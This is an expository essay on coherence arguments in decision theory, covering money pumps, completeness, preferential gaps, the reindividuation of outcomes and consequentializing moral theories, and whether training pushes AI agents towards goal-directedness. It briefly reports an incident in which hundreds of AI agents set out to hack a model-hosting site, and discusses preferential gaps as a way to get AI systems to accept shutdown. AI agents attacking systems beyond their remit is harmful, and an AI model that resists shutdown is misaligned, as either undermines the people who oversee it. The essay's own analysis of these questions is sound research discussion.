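Yudkowsky's own summary, which Richard Ngo quotes in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), is more careful than the claim that advanced machines will satisfy the axioms perfectly. According to Yudkowsky, when an agent violates the axioms, some available alternative would do better. A process strong enough to produce a very capable agent should remove the violations that are easy to find, including any that a human can predict. We should therefore not expect to be able to name in advance an inconsistency that such an agent will show. It may still have inconsistencies that are too obscure to exploit or not worth fixing.

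The view that capable agents are pushed towards maximising utility has to be reconciled with the fact that every policy maximises some utility function. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that this fact shows only that coherence never makes a behaviour impossible, and that coherence could still make some behaviours much less likely. She also thinks an agent's coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs that produce its behaviour, not just on whether an observer can find a utility function that fits it.

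She compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but we expect the second couple to resolve their conflict eventually and drive off.

Her more realistic example is a software assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 and cannot go to the classes. Although one could invent a utility function that ranks this exact sequence highest, if the assistant really wants its owner to have a better membership and more money, but weighs the two differently each time, it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

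Grace describes three ways this pressure could work. The agent might reform its own preferences, the people or processes that make it might reform them, or coherent agents might outcompete incoherent ones. According to AI Impacts, self-reform requires that the agent can detect the inconsistency and alter its own preferences, and that the likely loss is large enough to deserve attention. The agent must also treat the loss as a reason to change. It might instead conclude that losing the money was good, since each exchange was good.

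Grace guesses that when an agent reforms its incoherent preferences, it usually becomes a less conflicted version of the same agent. For example, an agent that treats a red ball as worth anything from ten to fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting a particular sequence of trades for its own sake. Having settled on twelve, it wastes less and pursues its aims more effectively, so greater coherence would tend to make agents more goal-directed.

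This seems plausible, but Grace doesn't estimate how strong the pressure is. She points out that hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution have not made humans coherent. Many people still violate the independence axiom in the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between lotteries, and stand by their answers. She adds that this is weak evidence about machines, which may be much easier to alter.

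### What reason requires and what training produces

People use money pumps to support two claims that need different evidence. Gustafsson argues that rationality requires agents to satisfy the axioms. Omohundro and Yudkowsky predicted that training, design or competition will produce agents that satisfy them. Either claim could be true without the other. The axioms could be requirements of rationality that no real agent meets. Or competition could favour agents that satisfy an axiom even though violating it is rational, as it may be for someone who cannot rank a career in law against one as a clarinettist.

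In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) suggests that competition may over time select for agents that we can model well as maximising an objective, even if nobody designed them that way, because agents with circular preferences end up poorer. He adds that reinforcement learning, the main method for training AI agents, scores an agent's actions with a numerical reward and so contains an explicit objective. But he also notes that exact expected utility maximisation over long sequences of actions needs an unrealistic amount of computing.

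Levine introduces von Neumann and Morgenstern's result as an example of the "coherence theorems" that support this picture. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected to this use of the term. People often say the coherence argument rests on a theorem that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley examined the theorems that people cite and found that none of them establishes the claim about dominated strategies.

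| Result | What it assumes | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem | All four axioms, and known probabilities | The agent maximises expected utility |
| Savage's theorem | Axioms about preferences between acts, including completeness and transitivity | The same, with probabilities derived from the preferences |
| Dutch book arguments | The agent bets at odds that match its degrees of belief | Degrees of belief that break the rules of probability expose it to a sure loss |
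| Complete class theorem | Complete and transitive preferences | A policy is undominated only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities |

The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage assume the axioms, so showing that violating an axiom leads to losses requires a separate argument.

Dutch book arguments involve losses, but they restrict only beliefs. For example, an agent that is 60% confident of rain and 60% confident of no rain will pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. It spends £1.20 and is certain to get back only £1. Lowering one of its confidence levels to 40% removes the sure loss, but the agent may still have circular preferences between fruits.

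Thornley also criticised Omohundro's attempt to derive expected utility maximisation from the absence of vulnerabilities. Omohundro had ignored completeness, and so assumed that an agent without circular preferences must have a full ranking. The person choosing between law and the clarinet has no circular preferences but lacks a full ranking. Omohundro had also ignored continuity, and for choices under risk he relied on work that already assumed every axiom except independence.

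### Adding the missing premise

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that the mistake is harmless, because adding one premise gives a true theorem. The theorem is that an agent with complete and transitive preferences is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. Thornley agrees that this follows from the complete class theorem.

Maya's umbrella shows how the theorem works. As before, the umbrella is worth 8 in any weather, and taking nothing is worth 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. Now she could also wear a hat, worth 8.5 if it stays dry and 3 if it rains. The hat is better than the umbrella in dry weather and better than nothing in the rain, so neither dominates it.

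But if Maya tosses a coin to decide between taking the umbrella and taking nothing, she averages 9 in dry weather and 4 in the rain, which beats the hat in both. No probability of rain makes the hat her best choice, because the umbrella is best if the chance of rain is above 20% and taking nothing is best if it is below. By the theorem, every undominated policy is optimal for some set of probabilities, even with more options and kinds of weather.

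The example relies on numbers for how much Maya likes each result, and it assumes that we may average them. The theorem supplies the probabilities but assumes that she can rank the results. Thornley therefore does not think the mistake is harmless. Completeness and transitivity are a large part of what the coherence argument was meant to prove, so the argument cannot start by assuming them.

Some readers thought Thornley overstated the case. One commenter on *there are no coherence theorems* objected that the cited theorems are real and concern a kind of coherence, and added that completeness seems quite reasonable. The name matters little, since one can call these results coherence theorems and still ask why an artificial agent would satisfy their assumptions.

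Completeness is especially important because the arguments for the other axioms depend on it. Suppose an agent violates transitivity by weakly preferring X to Y and Y to Z, but not X to Z. If its preferences are complete, it must strictly prefer Z to X. An agent holding X will then pay a penny to swap it for Z, and has no objection to swapping Z for Y and then Y for X, which leaves it with X again and a penny poorer. If its preferences are incomplete, it may have a preferential gap between X and Z, and then it has no reason to pay the penny. Gustafsson states that his money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness.

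### Turning down an option for good

The money pump for completeness uses a preferential gap. Ruth Chang suggested it in 1997, and Gustafsson develops it. Here A is the better-paid legal career, A− is the ordinary legal career, and B is the clarinet. The agent prefers A to A−, but has a preferential gap between B and each of them. It starts with A and is offered a swap for B. If it accepts, it is then offered a swap of B for A−. Its preferences don't rule out either swap. If it accepts both, it ends up with A− when it could have kept A.

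Unlike the circular trader's preferences, this agent's preferences permit the losing swaps without requiring them. Thornley therefore proposes a policy of never choosing an option worse than one the agent has already turned down. Once the agent has given up A, it refuses A− and keeps the clarinet. This does not go against its preferences, because it never preferred A− to the clarinet.

Thornley proves that the policy never forces the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what it will be offered, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The policy forces it to act against its preferences only if it prefers Y to Z but may not choose Y because Y is worse than X. In that case Z is also worse than X, by transitivity. But an agent that could foresee that both remaining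 options were worse than X would not have turned X down.

Applying the same policy to the circular trader shows why transitivity matters. At step 1 the trader turns down an apple that costs a penny. At step 2 the policy rules out the pear, which the trader likes less than that apple. At step 3 it rules out the quince, which the trader likes less than the pear, so the trader takes the free apple. The trader avoids the loss, but only by refusing a quince that it prefers to the apple. Unlike an agent with gaps in its preferences, an agent with circular preferences cannot avoid exploitation without giving up a preference.

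Gustafsson's argument rules out Thornley's policy by assuming that the rational choice depends only on the options still available. This assumption has some appeal, since A is gone and it is hard to see how its past availability could make A− worse now. But the agent's preferences do not decide between A− and the clarinet, so it needs some other way to choose, and it can use its memory of what it gave up without going against any of those preferences. Even if Gustafsson is right about rationality, an engineer could build a machine that follows Thornley's policy, so the assumption is a weak basis for predicting how capable agents will behave.

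Critics also worry about chance. Suppose a coin determines which careers the agent can choose between. On heads it chooses between law with an extra $1,000 and the ordinary clarinet career, and on tails between the clarinet with an extra $1,000 and ordinary law. It has no preference within either pair. Using the earlier scores for comfort and artistic life, its four possible plans have these averages:

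| On heads | On tails | Comfort | Artistic life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law with $1,000 more | Law | 6.05 | 4.05 |
| Law with $1,000 more | Clarinet with $1,000 more | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Clarinet | Clarinet with $1,000 more | 4.05 | 6.05 |
| Clarinet | Law | 5 | 5 |

As in Hare's puzzle, the last plan is worse than the second on both standards. An agent that waits for the coin toss could still easily end up following the last plan. Thornley's policy does not prevent this, because the agent has not turned anything down before the toss. The agent suffers no certain loss, since however the coin lands, it does not prefer the career it gave up. But before the toss, it would have preferred the second plan.

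An agent can deal with this by choosing a plan in advance and keeping to it. In 2023, Sami Petersen formalised a rule of this kind for agents that have incomplete preferences and compare whole plans. Critics reply that such an agent gradually completes its preferences, because each commitment limits what it may do later. Petersen calls this effect trammelling. In the example the effect is mild, because the agent has to avoid only the last plan and does not rank the other three.

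Thornley gives a more general answer to the worry about chance. If an agent knows that a better option is available, it won't choose a worse one. If it doesn't know, any loss is due to its ignorance, and an agent with complete preferences could suffer the same loss.

Bales nevertheless suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds for his purposes. He wants only a model that predicts what an agent will do, whereas Thornley asks whether the agent really decides by maximising expected utility. Both could be right. Each of the three unbeaten plans maximises some weighted sum of comfort and artistic life, so an observer who saw the agent follow one of them could describe the agent as a utility maximiser, but the description would be wrong about what the agent might do next time.

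The dispute also matters in practice, because Thornley thinks training AI systems to have preferential gaps is a promising way to get them to accept being shut down. If the coherence argument were sound, capable agents would tend to lose those gaps.

### A penny to avoid any risk

Bales finds another gap in the argument. Even if money pumps establish completeness, transitivity and independence, nobody has produced one for continuity. The closest thing to one, which Bales takes from Gustafsson, involves an agent like Arlo. Suppose Arlo refuses every risk of torture, so that he would take a certain $10 over any gamble between $100 and torture.

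Arlo presumably prefers $99.99 to $10. By transitivity, he then prefers a certain $99.99 to $100 with any risk of torture. He will therefore pay a penny to remove the risk whether it is 10%, 0.1% or one in a trillion, even though the benefit shrinks towards nothing.

Each time Arlo pays, he removes a real risk of being tortured, which he considers terrible. His payments are therefore not a guaranteed loss, though they may look foolish. Bales calls this pattern quasi-exploitation.

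Bales sees no good reason to expect that advanced AI will avoid quasi-exploitation too, a prediction that could repair the coherence argument. A system designed to promote wellbeing might treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and accept a fixed loss to avoid any chance of it. Such a system would not necessarily be easy to cheat. If a stranger promised it infinite value for £100, it would have to consider whether the stranger was lying and whether some other use of £100 had a better chance of producing infinite value.

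Another option is to drop continuity. Mathematicians have had models of utility without it since the 1950s, but a theory with fewer axioms excludes less behaviour and may predict very little. Bales also takes seriously the idea of keeping continuity only as a modelling assumption. The theory is then simple, but its users need to remember that nothing forces real agents to satisfy the axiom.

### Company boards and the cost of consistency

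Even if every violation of the axioms were exploitable, it would not follow that capable agents have none. Bales mentions company boards, which operate under strong competitive pressure and often decide by majority vote. Suppose three directors rank three options as follows:

| Director | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

Alice and Bob vote for X over Y, Bob and Carol for Y over Z, and Carol and Alice for Z over X. Each director's preferences are transitive, but the board's are circular. In principle, someone could charge the board a fee to switch from Z to Y, another to switch from Y to X, and another to switch from X back to Z.

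Companies keep majority voting anyway. Bales infers that either such exploitation is rarely a serious problem in practice or the benefits of voting outweigh it. Democracies can also have what amount to circular preferences, because successive governments can reverse each other's choices. He admits that these comparisons are only suggestive. A board is also a group with conflicting members, and a single machine may become consistent more easily. But the examples show that an exploitable inconsistency can survive strong competition for a long time.

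Greater intelligence might even make consistency harder. Researchers have observed that many animals come closer than humans to satisfying the axioms. This may be because a more intelligent agent distinguishes more situations and has more detailed preferences about them, which creates more opportunities for inconsistency.

Bales then weighs the benefits of immunity to exploitation against its drawbacks. An exploitable preference does harm only if somebody discovers it, wants to take advantage of it and has the right things to trade. Someone in that position can usually exploit the agent in other ways. Fraudsters use false information, and investors profit from knowing more than the people they trade with. An agent that satisfies every axiom is still vulnerable to both.

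Making a system consistent may take substantial effort. That effort could instead go into making the system better at, say, financial reasoning, which might protect it more than consistency would. Calculating expected utilities over a detailed description of the world is also computationally intractable, so a real system can at best approximate expected utility maximisation.

A third problem arises when an AI system helps to train its successor. Suppose the system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and makes its successor consistent by giving it a preference for A over C. The successor will then give up resources to get A instead of C, even though the original system prefers C.

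Bales concludes that full immunity to exploitation is probably not worth achieving. He still accepts the weaker prediction that pressure to avoid exploitation will push AI systems somewhat closer to expected utility maximisation, mainly in situations they meet often or where exploitation is a serious risk. This is close to Grace's view. He also concedes that an agent can lose through an ordinary series of events, without anybody trying to exploit it, which gives it some reason to remove the inconsistencies that naturally come up.

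### Training on later outcomes

Ordinary losses of this kind are central to Yudkowsky's more recent defence of the argument, which he made in a comment under Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, a 2018 post that uses the twitching robot as an example. Yudkowsky mentions the Hugging Face incident, in which hundreds of AI agents set out to hack a site that hosts AI models. Levine dates the incident to July 2026, so Yudkowsky and those who replied to him were writing in the second half of 2026.

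Yudkowsky argues that almost any training environment that grades later outcomes will give low scores to strategies that go round in circles. Natural selection does the same, which is why animals mostly behave as if they had ranked desires. A critic could suppose that an agent values the circular trades themselves, as when we gave each fruit a different utility on each date. Yudkowsky replies that training would remove that preference, because an agent acting on it would score badly.

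Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, answered that this argument has two parts. The first is that the agent cares about outcomes, for some reason that needs stating. The second is that a highly competent agent that cares about outcomes will behave in the ways people worry about. Byrnes takes Shah's point to be simply that the first part cannot be left out. He agrees that training can make an agent care about outcomes, and says that developers already train AI systems this way, for example by rewarding correct answers to problems that a computer can check. He strongly expects powerful AI systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but thinks it important for safety research that no theorem guarantees this.

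Shah's post had separated the claim that intelligence alone makes an agent goal-directed from the claim that humans are likely to build goal-directed agents, and criticised only the first. Yudkowsky's comment relies on facts about training, so it fits the second. It remains uncertain whether training on outcomes produces agents that care about outcomes. Levine warns that an agent trained to maximise a reward often does not adopt that reward as its own aim, especially when used in conditions unlike those of its training.

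John Wentworth's *coherence of caches and agents* gives the mathematics behind Byrnes's point. Suppose an agent assigns each state a number for its prospects from there, and gives 5 to a state from which it can move only to states valued at 3 and 4. If only the final result matters, this is a mistake, because its prospects cannot be better than those of the best state it can reach. But if the steps themselves can have value, a bonus of 1 for moving to the state valued at 4 makes the numbers consistent. The right bonuses can make any set of values consistent, so coherence restricts the agent only if we exclude such bonuses. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, from August 2024, excludes them by assuming that the agent gets no reward before the final state.

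Byrnes also imagines a class of teenagers playing a pretend stock market. They don't care about finishing with a lot of fake money and all want to make the prices spell out their favourite numbers, so they would miss obvious chances to make a profit. Another commenter replied that these students would soon run out of money, leaving the market to those who traded more consistently, and that random differences between the students would be enough to start this shift. That may be true if the game lasts long enough, but it depends on a rule that gives richer players more influence over prices.

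## How finely outcomes may be distinguished

The case of Sen's polite guest shows that whether an agent's choices are consistent depends on which of its options we count as the same. Critics who think the axioms rule out real values and those who think they rule out nothing mostly disagree about this. No choices can violate transitivity if "x when y was available" may always count as a different outcome from "x when z was available", but if it may never count as different, polite choices like the guest's are classed as irrational.

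### Counting the possible choices

Suppose there are three options, and an agent picks exactly one from every menu of two or more. There are three menus of two options and one of three, so the agent could make its choices in 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 ways. A strict ranking, meaning one without ties, determines all four choices. There are six strict rankings of three options, and each leads to a different set of choices, so only 6 of the 24 ways fit a ranking.

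With four options there are six pairs, four triples and one menu of all four, so there are 2⁶ × 3⁴ × 4 = 20,736 ways to choose one option from each menu.

| Options | Ways to choose | Ways that fit a strict ranking | Share that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24 | 6 | 1 in 4 |
| 4 | 20,736 | 24 | 1 in 864 |
| 5 | 309,586,821,120 | 120 | about 1 in 2.6 billion |

When the options are described this way, the theory is very demanding and makes predictions. If an agent with a strict ranking picks A over B and B over C, it must pick A over C, and must also pick A when all three are available.

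If we label each outcome with the menu it came from, "A from the menu of A and B" and "A from the menu of A and C" are different outcomes. The three options become nine outcomes, each of which appears on only one menu. We can then give a utility of 1 to whatever the agent picks from each menu and 0 to everything else, much as Shah's construction does for the twitching robot. All 24 ways of choosing now maximise utility, and so do all 20,736 with four options.

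The predictions also disappear. Nine outcomes have 362,880 strict rankings, and each of the 24 ways of choosing fits exactly 15,120 of them. We cannot use the agent's choices from the three pairs to predict its choice from all three options, because none of the outcomes on that menu appeared in any of the pairs.

### Maurice's holidays

The philosopher John Broome's example of a man called Maurice shows why one might want some labels but not all of them. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him, and prefers Rome to mountaineering, which frightens him. But if the choice is between home and mountaineering, he goes mountaineering, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home. (Choosing Rome over the mountains strikes him as cultured, so cowardice doesn't come into it.)

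His preferences go round in a circle, yet his explanation makes sense. We can remove the circle by splitting "home" in two, which gives this ranking, from best to worst:

1. Home, having turned down Rome
2. Rome
3. Mountaineering
4. Home, having turned down mountaineering

This allows far fewer patterns of choice than labelling everything does. Suppose Maurice distinguishes only between staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering and staying at home when he couldn't. Then 10 of the 24 ways of choosing fit some strict ranking, compared with 6 if he draws no distinctions. Given his choices between pairs, he must pick Rome when all three holidays are available, because staying at home would again be cowardly. If he stayed at home, this explanation of his choices would be wrong.

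But the axioms don't limit us to one distinction. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović 2024) describes an investor, Herb, whose only objective is a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates buying Fiat when he could have had Volkswagen but likes it when the alternative is Renault. If we split "Fiat" in two, as we split "home", Herb's preferences become transitive too.

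*Can a Humean be moderate?* (Broome, 1993) distinguishes extreme Humeans from moderate ones. Extreme Humeans think that no preference or combination of preferences is irrational. Moderate Humeans agree that no preference is irrational by itself, but think that some combinations are. They expect people to take suitable means to their ends and to have consistent preferences, including transitive ones. Most economists who hold the neutral view are moderate Humeans.

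Broome argues that the moderate position is unstable. Maurice prefers one way of staying at home to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to the other way of staying at home, so by transitivity he must prefer the first way of staying at home to the second. He is irrational if reason requires him to be indifferent between the two, but not if it allows this preference. We therefore cannot use transitivity to judge whether Maurice is rational until we know whether the preference is allowed.

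A rule that Broome calls a "rational requirement of indifference" would settle such cases. It requires an agent to be indifferent between two outcomes unless they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one. Alternatively, we could count outcomes as different only if they differ in such a way, which has much the same effect. Both rules are claims about what it is reasonable to care about, and a Humean cannot accept such claims. But Broome thinks that without these rules a Humean has to allow any pattern of preferences between options that people can actually choose. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) quotes him as saying that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean".

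Broome's own test is whether a difference affects how good the outcome is. If turning down the mountains really is cowardly, staying at home after doing so is worse than staying at home otherwise, and Maurice may treat the two differently. Filipović doubts that this test can be applied without already knowing the answer. Suppose Maurice would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. It isn't clear whether feeling silly makes the outcome worse in the relevant sense. If it does, we need to know why Herb's hatred of certain pairings doesn't. Broome seems to need a list of acceptable feelings, and an agent might reasonably ask why it should ignore something it cares about just because the feeling isn't on the list.

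These difficulties are serious, and Broome shares them with anyone who agrees with Parfit that it is irrational to ignore pain on future Tuesdays. They too have to say which concerns are reasonable and why.

### Everything that matters to the agent

Economists usually avoid such claims by letting what the agent cares about determine how finely outcomes are distinguished. The economist Kenneth Arrow wrote in 1970 that the description of an option must include "everything that matters to the agent", a phrase Hausman quotes in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*. Maurice cares about cowardice, so it belongs in the description of his holidays whether or not he ought to care about it.

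Arrow's rule requires a description to include everything important, but it doesn't forbid unnecessary detail. Such detail is harmless as long as the agent is indifferent to it. For example, we could describe each of Maurice's holidays twice, once for each colour of suitcase. If he doesn't care about the colour, each holiday has the same utility in both versions and the axioms are as demanding as before. Extra detail makes the axioms empty only when we also let the agent's preferences vary with it in any way we like.

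Mamou uses a similar idea to defend the moderate Humean. Textbook problems about betting on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn rely on the assumption that you care about the money and take no pleasure in the colour itself. Every description of a decision relies on a similar assumption, that it includes everything the agent cares about. Maurice can say that this is true of the short list of holidays, in which case his preferences are irrational, or of the longer list, in which case they are not, but he can't say both. Mamou thinks a separate theory has to settle which description is right, so decision theory is not at fault for leaving the question open.

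Mamou's example of the Asian disease problem, from experiments by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, shows how much people's preferences can depend on how outcomes are described. A disease is expected to kill 600 people. Most people prefer a programme that will save 200 to one with a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody. But when the first programme is described as one under which 400 will die, and the second as one with a 1/3 chance that nobody will die and a 2/3 chance that all 600 will, most people prefer the second. We can call this inconsistent only if we make an assumption about people's values, that they care about how many live and die and not about whether someone describes the survivors as "saved". That assumption seems safe here.

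Filipović replies that Herb could use Mamou's defence just as well as Maurice. Herb would insist that it matters to him which shares he turned down, so the longer description of his options is the complete one. Mamou admits that an argument against the Humean might still succeed within the separate theory of descriptions. So the defence mostly moves Broome's problem into that theory, although it stops an agent from switching descriptions whenever one is inconvenient.

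### Choices nobody could face

James Dreier offered a better reply in *Rational preference*. He lets Maurice distinguish the two ways of staying at home, but only if the difference really matters to Maurice. Dreier says he hopes decision theory can serve as a theory of practical rationality, because he finds the Humean view attractive.

Splitting "home" in two commits Maurice to further preferences. He ranks staying home after turning down Rome above going to Rome, and he ranks Rome above mountaineering. By transitivity, he must prefer staying home after turning down Rome to mountaineering. He can never face that choice, because if he could go mountaineering, staying home would mean turning that down as well. Dreier thinks Maurice can still have the preference, because he can imagine staying home without cowardice and ask himself whether he would like that better than climbing a mountain.

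If he would, his preferences are transitive and he is rational. If he failed to notice that his preferences were circular, or noticed but saw no difference between the two ways of staying at home, he is irrational. A Humean can say this without claiming that cowardice is worth caring about.

The standard theory already relies on preferences between things that nobody could choose between. As Filipović points out, Savage's theory includes acts that lead to the same outcome whatever happens, and such acts are rarely available. In the example of the parent with one treat and two children, we can make the parent's preference for tossing a coin fit expected utility by giving a higher utility to "Ann gets the treat after a fair toss" than to "Ann is simply given the treat". But the theorem then requires the parent to rank impossible lotteries, such as one that gives Ann a 90% chance of getting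 the treat after a fair toss, when a fair toss would give her a 50% chance.

Mamou objects that people can fail Dreier's test even though their preferences make as much sense as Maurice's. Mauricette makes the same choices as Maurice for different reasons. She prefers mountaineering to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. She prefers home to Rome because going to Italy when she could have stayed in her own country makes her homesick. If we ask whether she prefers staying home, having turned down Rome, to going mountaineering, she will probably say no.

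This shows that one has to test the distinction the agent actually draws. Mauricette distinguishes two ways of visiting Rome, and she passes the test if she prefers Rome without homesickness to staying at home. Mamou thinks expecting people to check so many imaginary comparisons is implausible. But they would need to do so only when their ordinary preferences seem circular, and only for the feature they offer as an explanation.

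Filipović objects that Herb passes the test too, because he may well prefer Fiat, after turning down Renault, to Volkswagen. Adding imaginary preferences to his real ones doesn't make him seem any more reasonable, and we could add them to any circular pattern.

However, two parts of Herb's description conflict. If a high return is his only objective, he doesn't care which shares he turned down, except as a sign of what the ones he buys will earn. He should therefore be indifferent between the two ways of buying Fiat, and his preferences are irrational by his own standards. If he cares about the pairings for their own sake, a high return is not his only objective. That concern is very strange, but moderate Humeans have always accepted strange concerns.

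So Dreier's reply succeeds against the claim that moderate Humeans must allow any combination of attitudes. But Broome still seems right about choices. Any pattern of choices could come from an agent with suitable imaginary preferences, so a theory based only on choices and consistency needs a rule about which differences between outcomes count. Economists who define preference as choice cannot use Dreier's reply, because it relies on preferences that no choice could reveal.

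### Selling Maurice the same holiday twice

Asking which descriptions protect an agent from losses may not settle how finely to describe outcomes. Suppose Maurice has a ticket for a mountaineering trip. He pays a little to exchange it for a trip to Rome, and a little more to give up Rome and stay at home. Someone then offers him the mountaineering trip again. Staying at home would now be cowardly, so he pays a third time to go. He ends up with his original ticket and less money, although his preferences between the finely described outcomes are transitive.

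Broome dismissed this as sharp practice, like stealing Maurice's shirt and selling it back to him, because the last offer makes staying at home worse than it was. Filipović replies that the trader uses no trick and knows nothing that Maurice doesn't. If transitive preferences are supposed to protect agents from losses, they should protect Maurice here. They don't, because people trade holidays, and nobody can buy "home, having turned down Rome" or be sure of keeping it when later offers come.

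Filipović seems right about this, and it weakens the link between money pumps and transitivity. The money-pump argument supports transitive preferences between things that can be traded, but not between outcomes that we have divided more finely to save the axiom.

Filipović therefore recommends describing outcomes as things an agent can have regardless of what else was on offer. An outcome's history may still count, so $100 received as a gift differs from $100 stolen. On this view Maurice's preferences really are intransitive but may still be rational, and transitivity is required only in some settings. If all three holidays are acceptable to him, for example, he can take the first one offered and ignore later offers. Describing outcomes this way keeps the axiom from becoming empty, but transitivity alone no longer distinguishes Maurice from Herb, so we need another way to explain what is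 wrong with Herb.

### Rewriting moral theories

Moral philosophers have a parallel dispute about consequentialism, the view that an act is right if and only if no available alternative has a better outcome. Critics give examples in which the best outcome seems to require a wrong act, such as breaking a promise to produce slightly more happiness. Dreier (1993) described a general reply, which is to include whatever is relevant under the rival theory in the consequences, so that a broken promise is itself a bad result. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, argues that any plausible rival can be rewritten in this way.

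Suppose one should keep a promise unless breaking it would do much more good. If keeping it would produce 10 units of wellbeing and breaking it 12, we can subtract 5 for the broken promise. The totals are then 10 and 7, so keeping the promise has the better outcome. If breaking it would produce 20 units, the totals are 10 and 15, and one should break it. If a theory never allows promises to be broken, we can rank outcomes by broken promises first and use wellbeing only to break ties, as Helen did with fuel efficiency and acceleration.

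A harder case comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*. Abe can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. Two broken promises are worse than one, so a shared ranking of outcomes implies that Abe should break his promise. Most people think he should keep it. Philosophers who want to express this judgment as a ranking of outcomes usually give each person a separate ranking, so that Abe's own broken promise counts for more in his ranking than in other people's.

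Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that some theories cannot be rewritten. He treats a moral theory as a rule that picks out the right options from any finite set, and proves that it amounts to maximising exactly one complete ranking of outcomes if and only if three conditions hold:

- Which options are right does not depend on who is choosing.
- At least one option is always right.
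- If x is right and y is wrong in one situation, y is never right in any situation where x is available.

The last condition is the weak axiom of revealed preference, applied to what is right instead of what an agent chooses, so Brown's proof resembles the proof that derives a ranking from an agent's choices.

His clearest example of a theory that resists is a form of utilitarianism that does not demand the best. An act is right if it produces at least 80% as much wellbeing as every alternative. Consider two situations with three options each:

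| Situation | First option | Second option | Third option | Needed to be right | Right options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 | 120 | 96 | First and third |
| 2 | 100 | 80 | 60 | 80 | First and second |

The first two options are the same in both situations. In situation 1 the first is right and the second is wrong, so a theory that maximises something must rank the first higher. In situation 2 both are right, so the theory must rank them equally, and no single ranking meets both requirements.

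A defender could say that the value of an outcome depends on the alternatives, so that 80 is as good as 100 when the other option is 60 but not when it is 120. This is the same as labelling outcomes by their menus. Brown answers that many different rankings would then fit the theory equally well, so there would be no such thing as *the* good that everyone should maximise. In the counting example, with three options and one right answer on each menu, 15,120 different rankings fit each possible set of verdicts.

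Brown's limit therefore depends partly on his insistence on a single ranking. Someone who drops that requirement can rewrite the 80% rule, but only by a method that would work for almost any verdicts. The method fails only for a theory that sometimes condemns every option, for instance because it forbids all violations of rights and every available act violates one. It fails there because a complete ranking of a finite menu always has at least one option at the top, however finely we label the outcomes. Dreier replies that such theories are implausible. The problem doesn't arise for agents, because they always do something, even if they only stay where they are.

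Even when a theory can be rewritten as one about maximising the good, philosophers disagree about what that achieves. Dreier suggests that the two versions differ no more than temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the same method can turn utilitarianism into a Kantian theory, by assuming that an act respects humanity if and only if it produces the most happiness. The two theories would agree about every act but give different reasons why lying is wrong. If the reasons matter, matching verdicts are not enough to show that a theory is really about maximising the good.

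### Finding out which differences count

For a particular agent, we can allow only some labels, using evidence about which differences the agent responds to, as long as that evidence does not come from the same choices we are trying to explain.

Suppose Maurice climbed a dangerous mountain last week, so nobody, including Maurice himself, could think him a coward. If cowardice explains his choices, he should now be willing to stay at home when someone invites him to go mountaineering. His options are the same as before, so a description of the outcome that mentions only those options would give no reason to expect the change. If he had not made that climb, he should be willing to pay a little to stop the invitation from arriving when he is about to choose between home and Rome, since it would prevent him from staying at home without seeming cowardly. Similarly, the polite guest should take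 the last apple in the bowl after learning that there are plenty more in the kitchen.

If Maurice passes these tests, we have good reason to split "home" into two outcomes, but no reason yet to split "Rome". Once we fix these labels, his later choices can again violate the axioms. If he chose home over Rome, then Rome over mountaineering, and then mountaineering over home when there was nothing cowardly about staying, he would have to find a new explanation or admit that his preferences were circular or had changed.

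We could test Herb by showing him that the shares he turns down have no effect on what he earns. If he then abandons his circular preferences, they were a mistake by his own standards. If he would still accept a lower return in order to turn down Renault instead of Volkswagen, he evidently cares about the pairings themselves. Broome and Dreier could then agree about everything Herb will do, and would disagree only about whether it is irrational to care about them.

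## When a utility function describes a real goal

Suppose tests like those for Maurice and Herb have settled which outcomes an agent distinguishes, and its choices fit a utility function U over those outcomes. Saying that the agent has the goal U may still be uninformative, since even the twitching robot fits some utility function. To say more, people either look for something inside the agent that U describes, or ask how well U predicts the agent's behaviour, especially when circumstances change.

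### Summaries and causes

Economists disagree about what a utility function describes. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) calls the two main positions behaviourism and mentalism. Behaviourists think a utility function only summarises an agent's choices. Mentalists think it describes a state of the agent that causes those choices, and that this state, like an electron, is real even though nobody can observe it directly.

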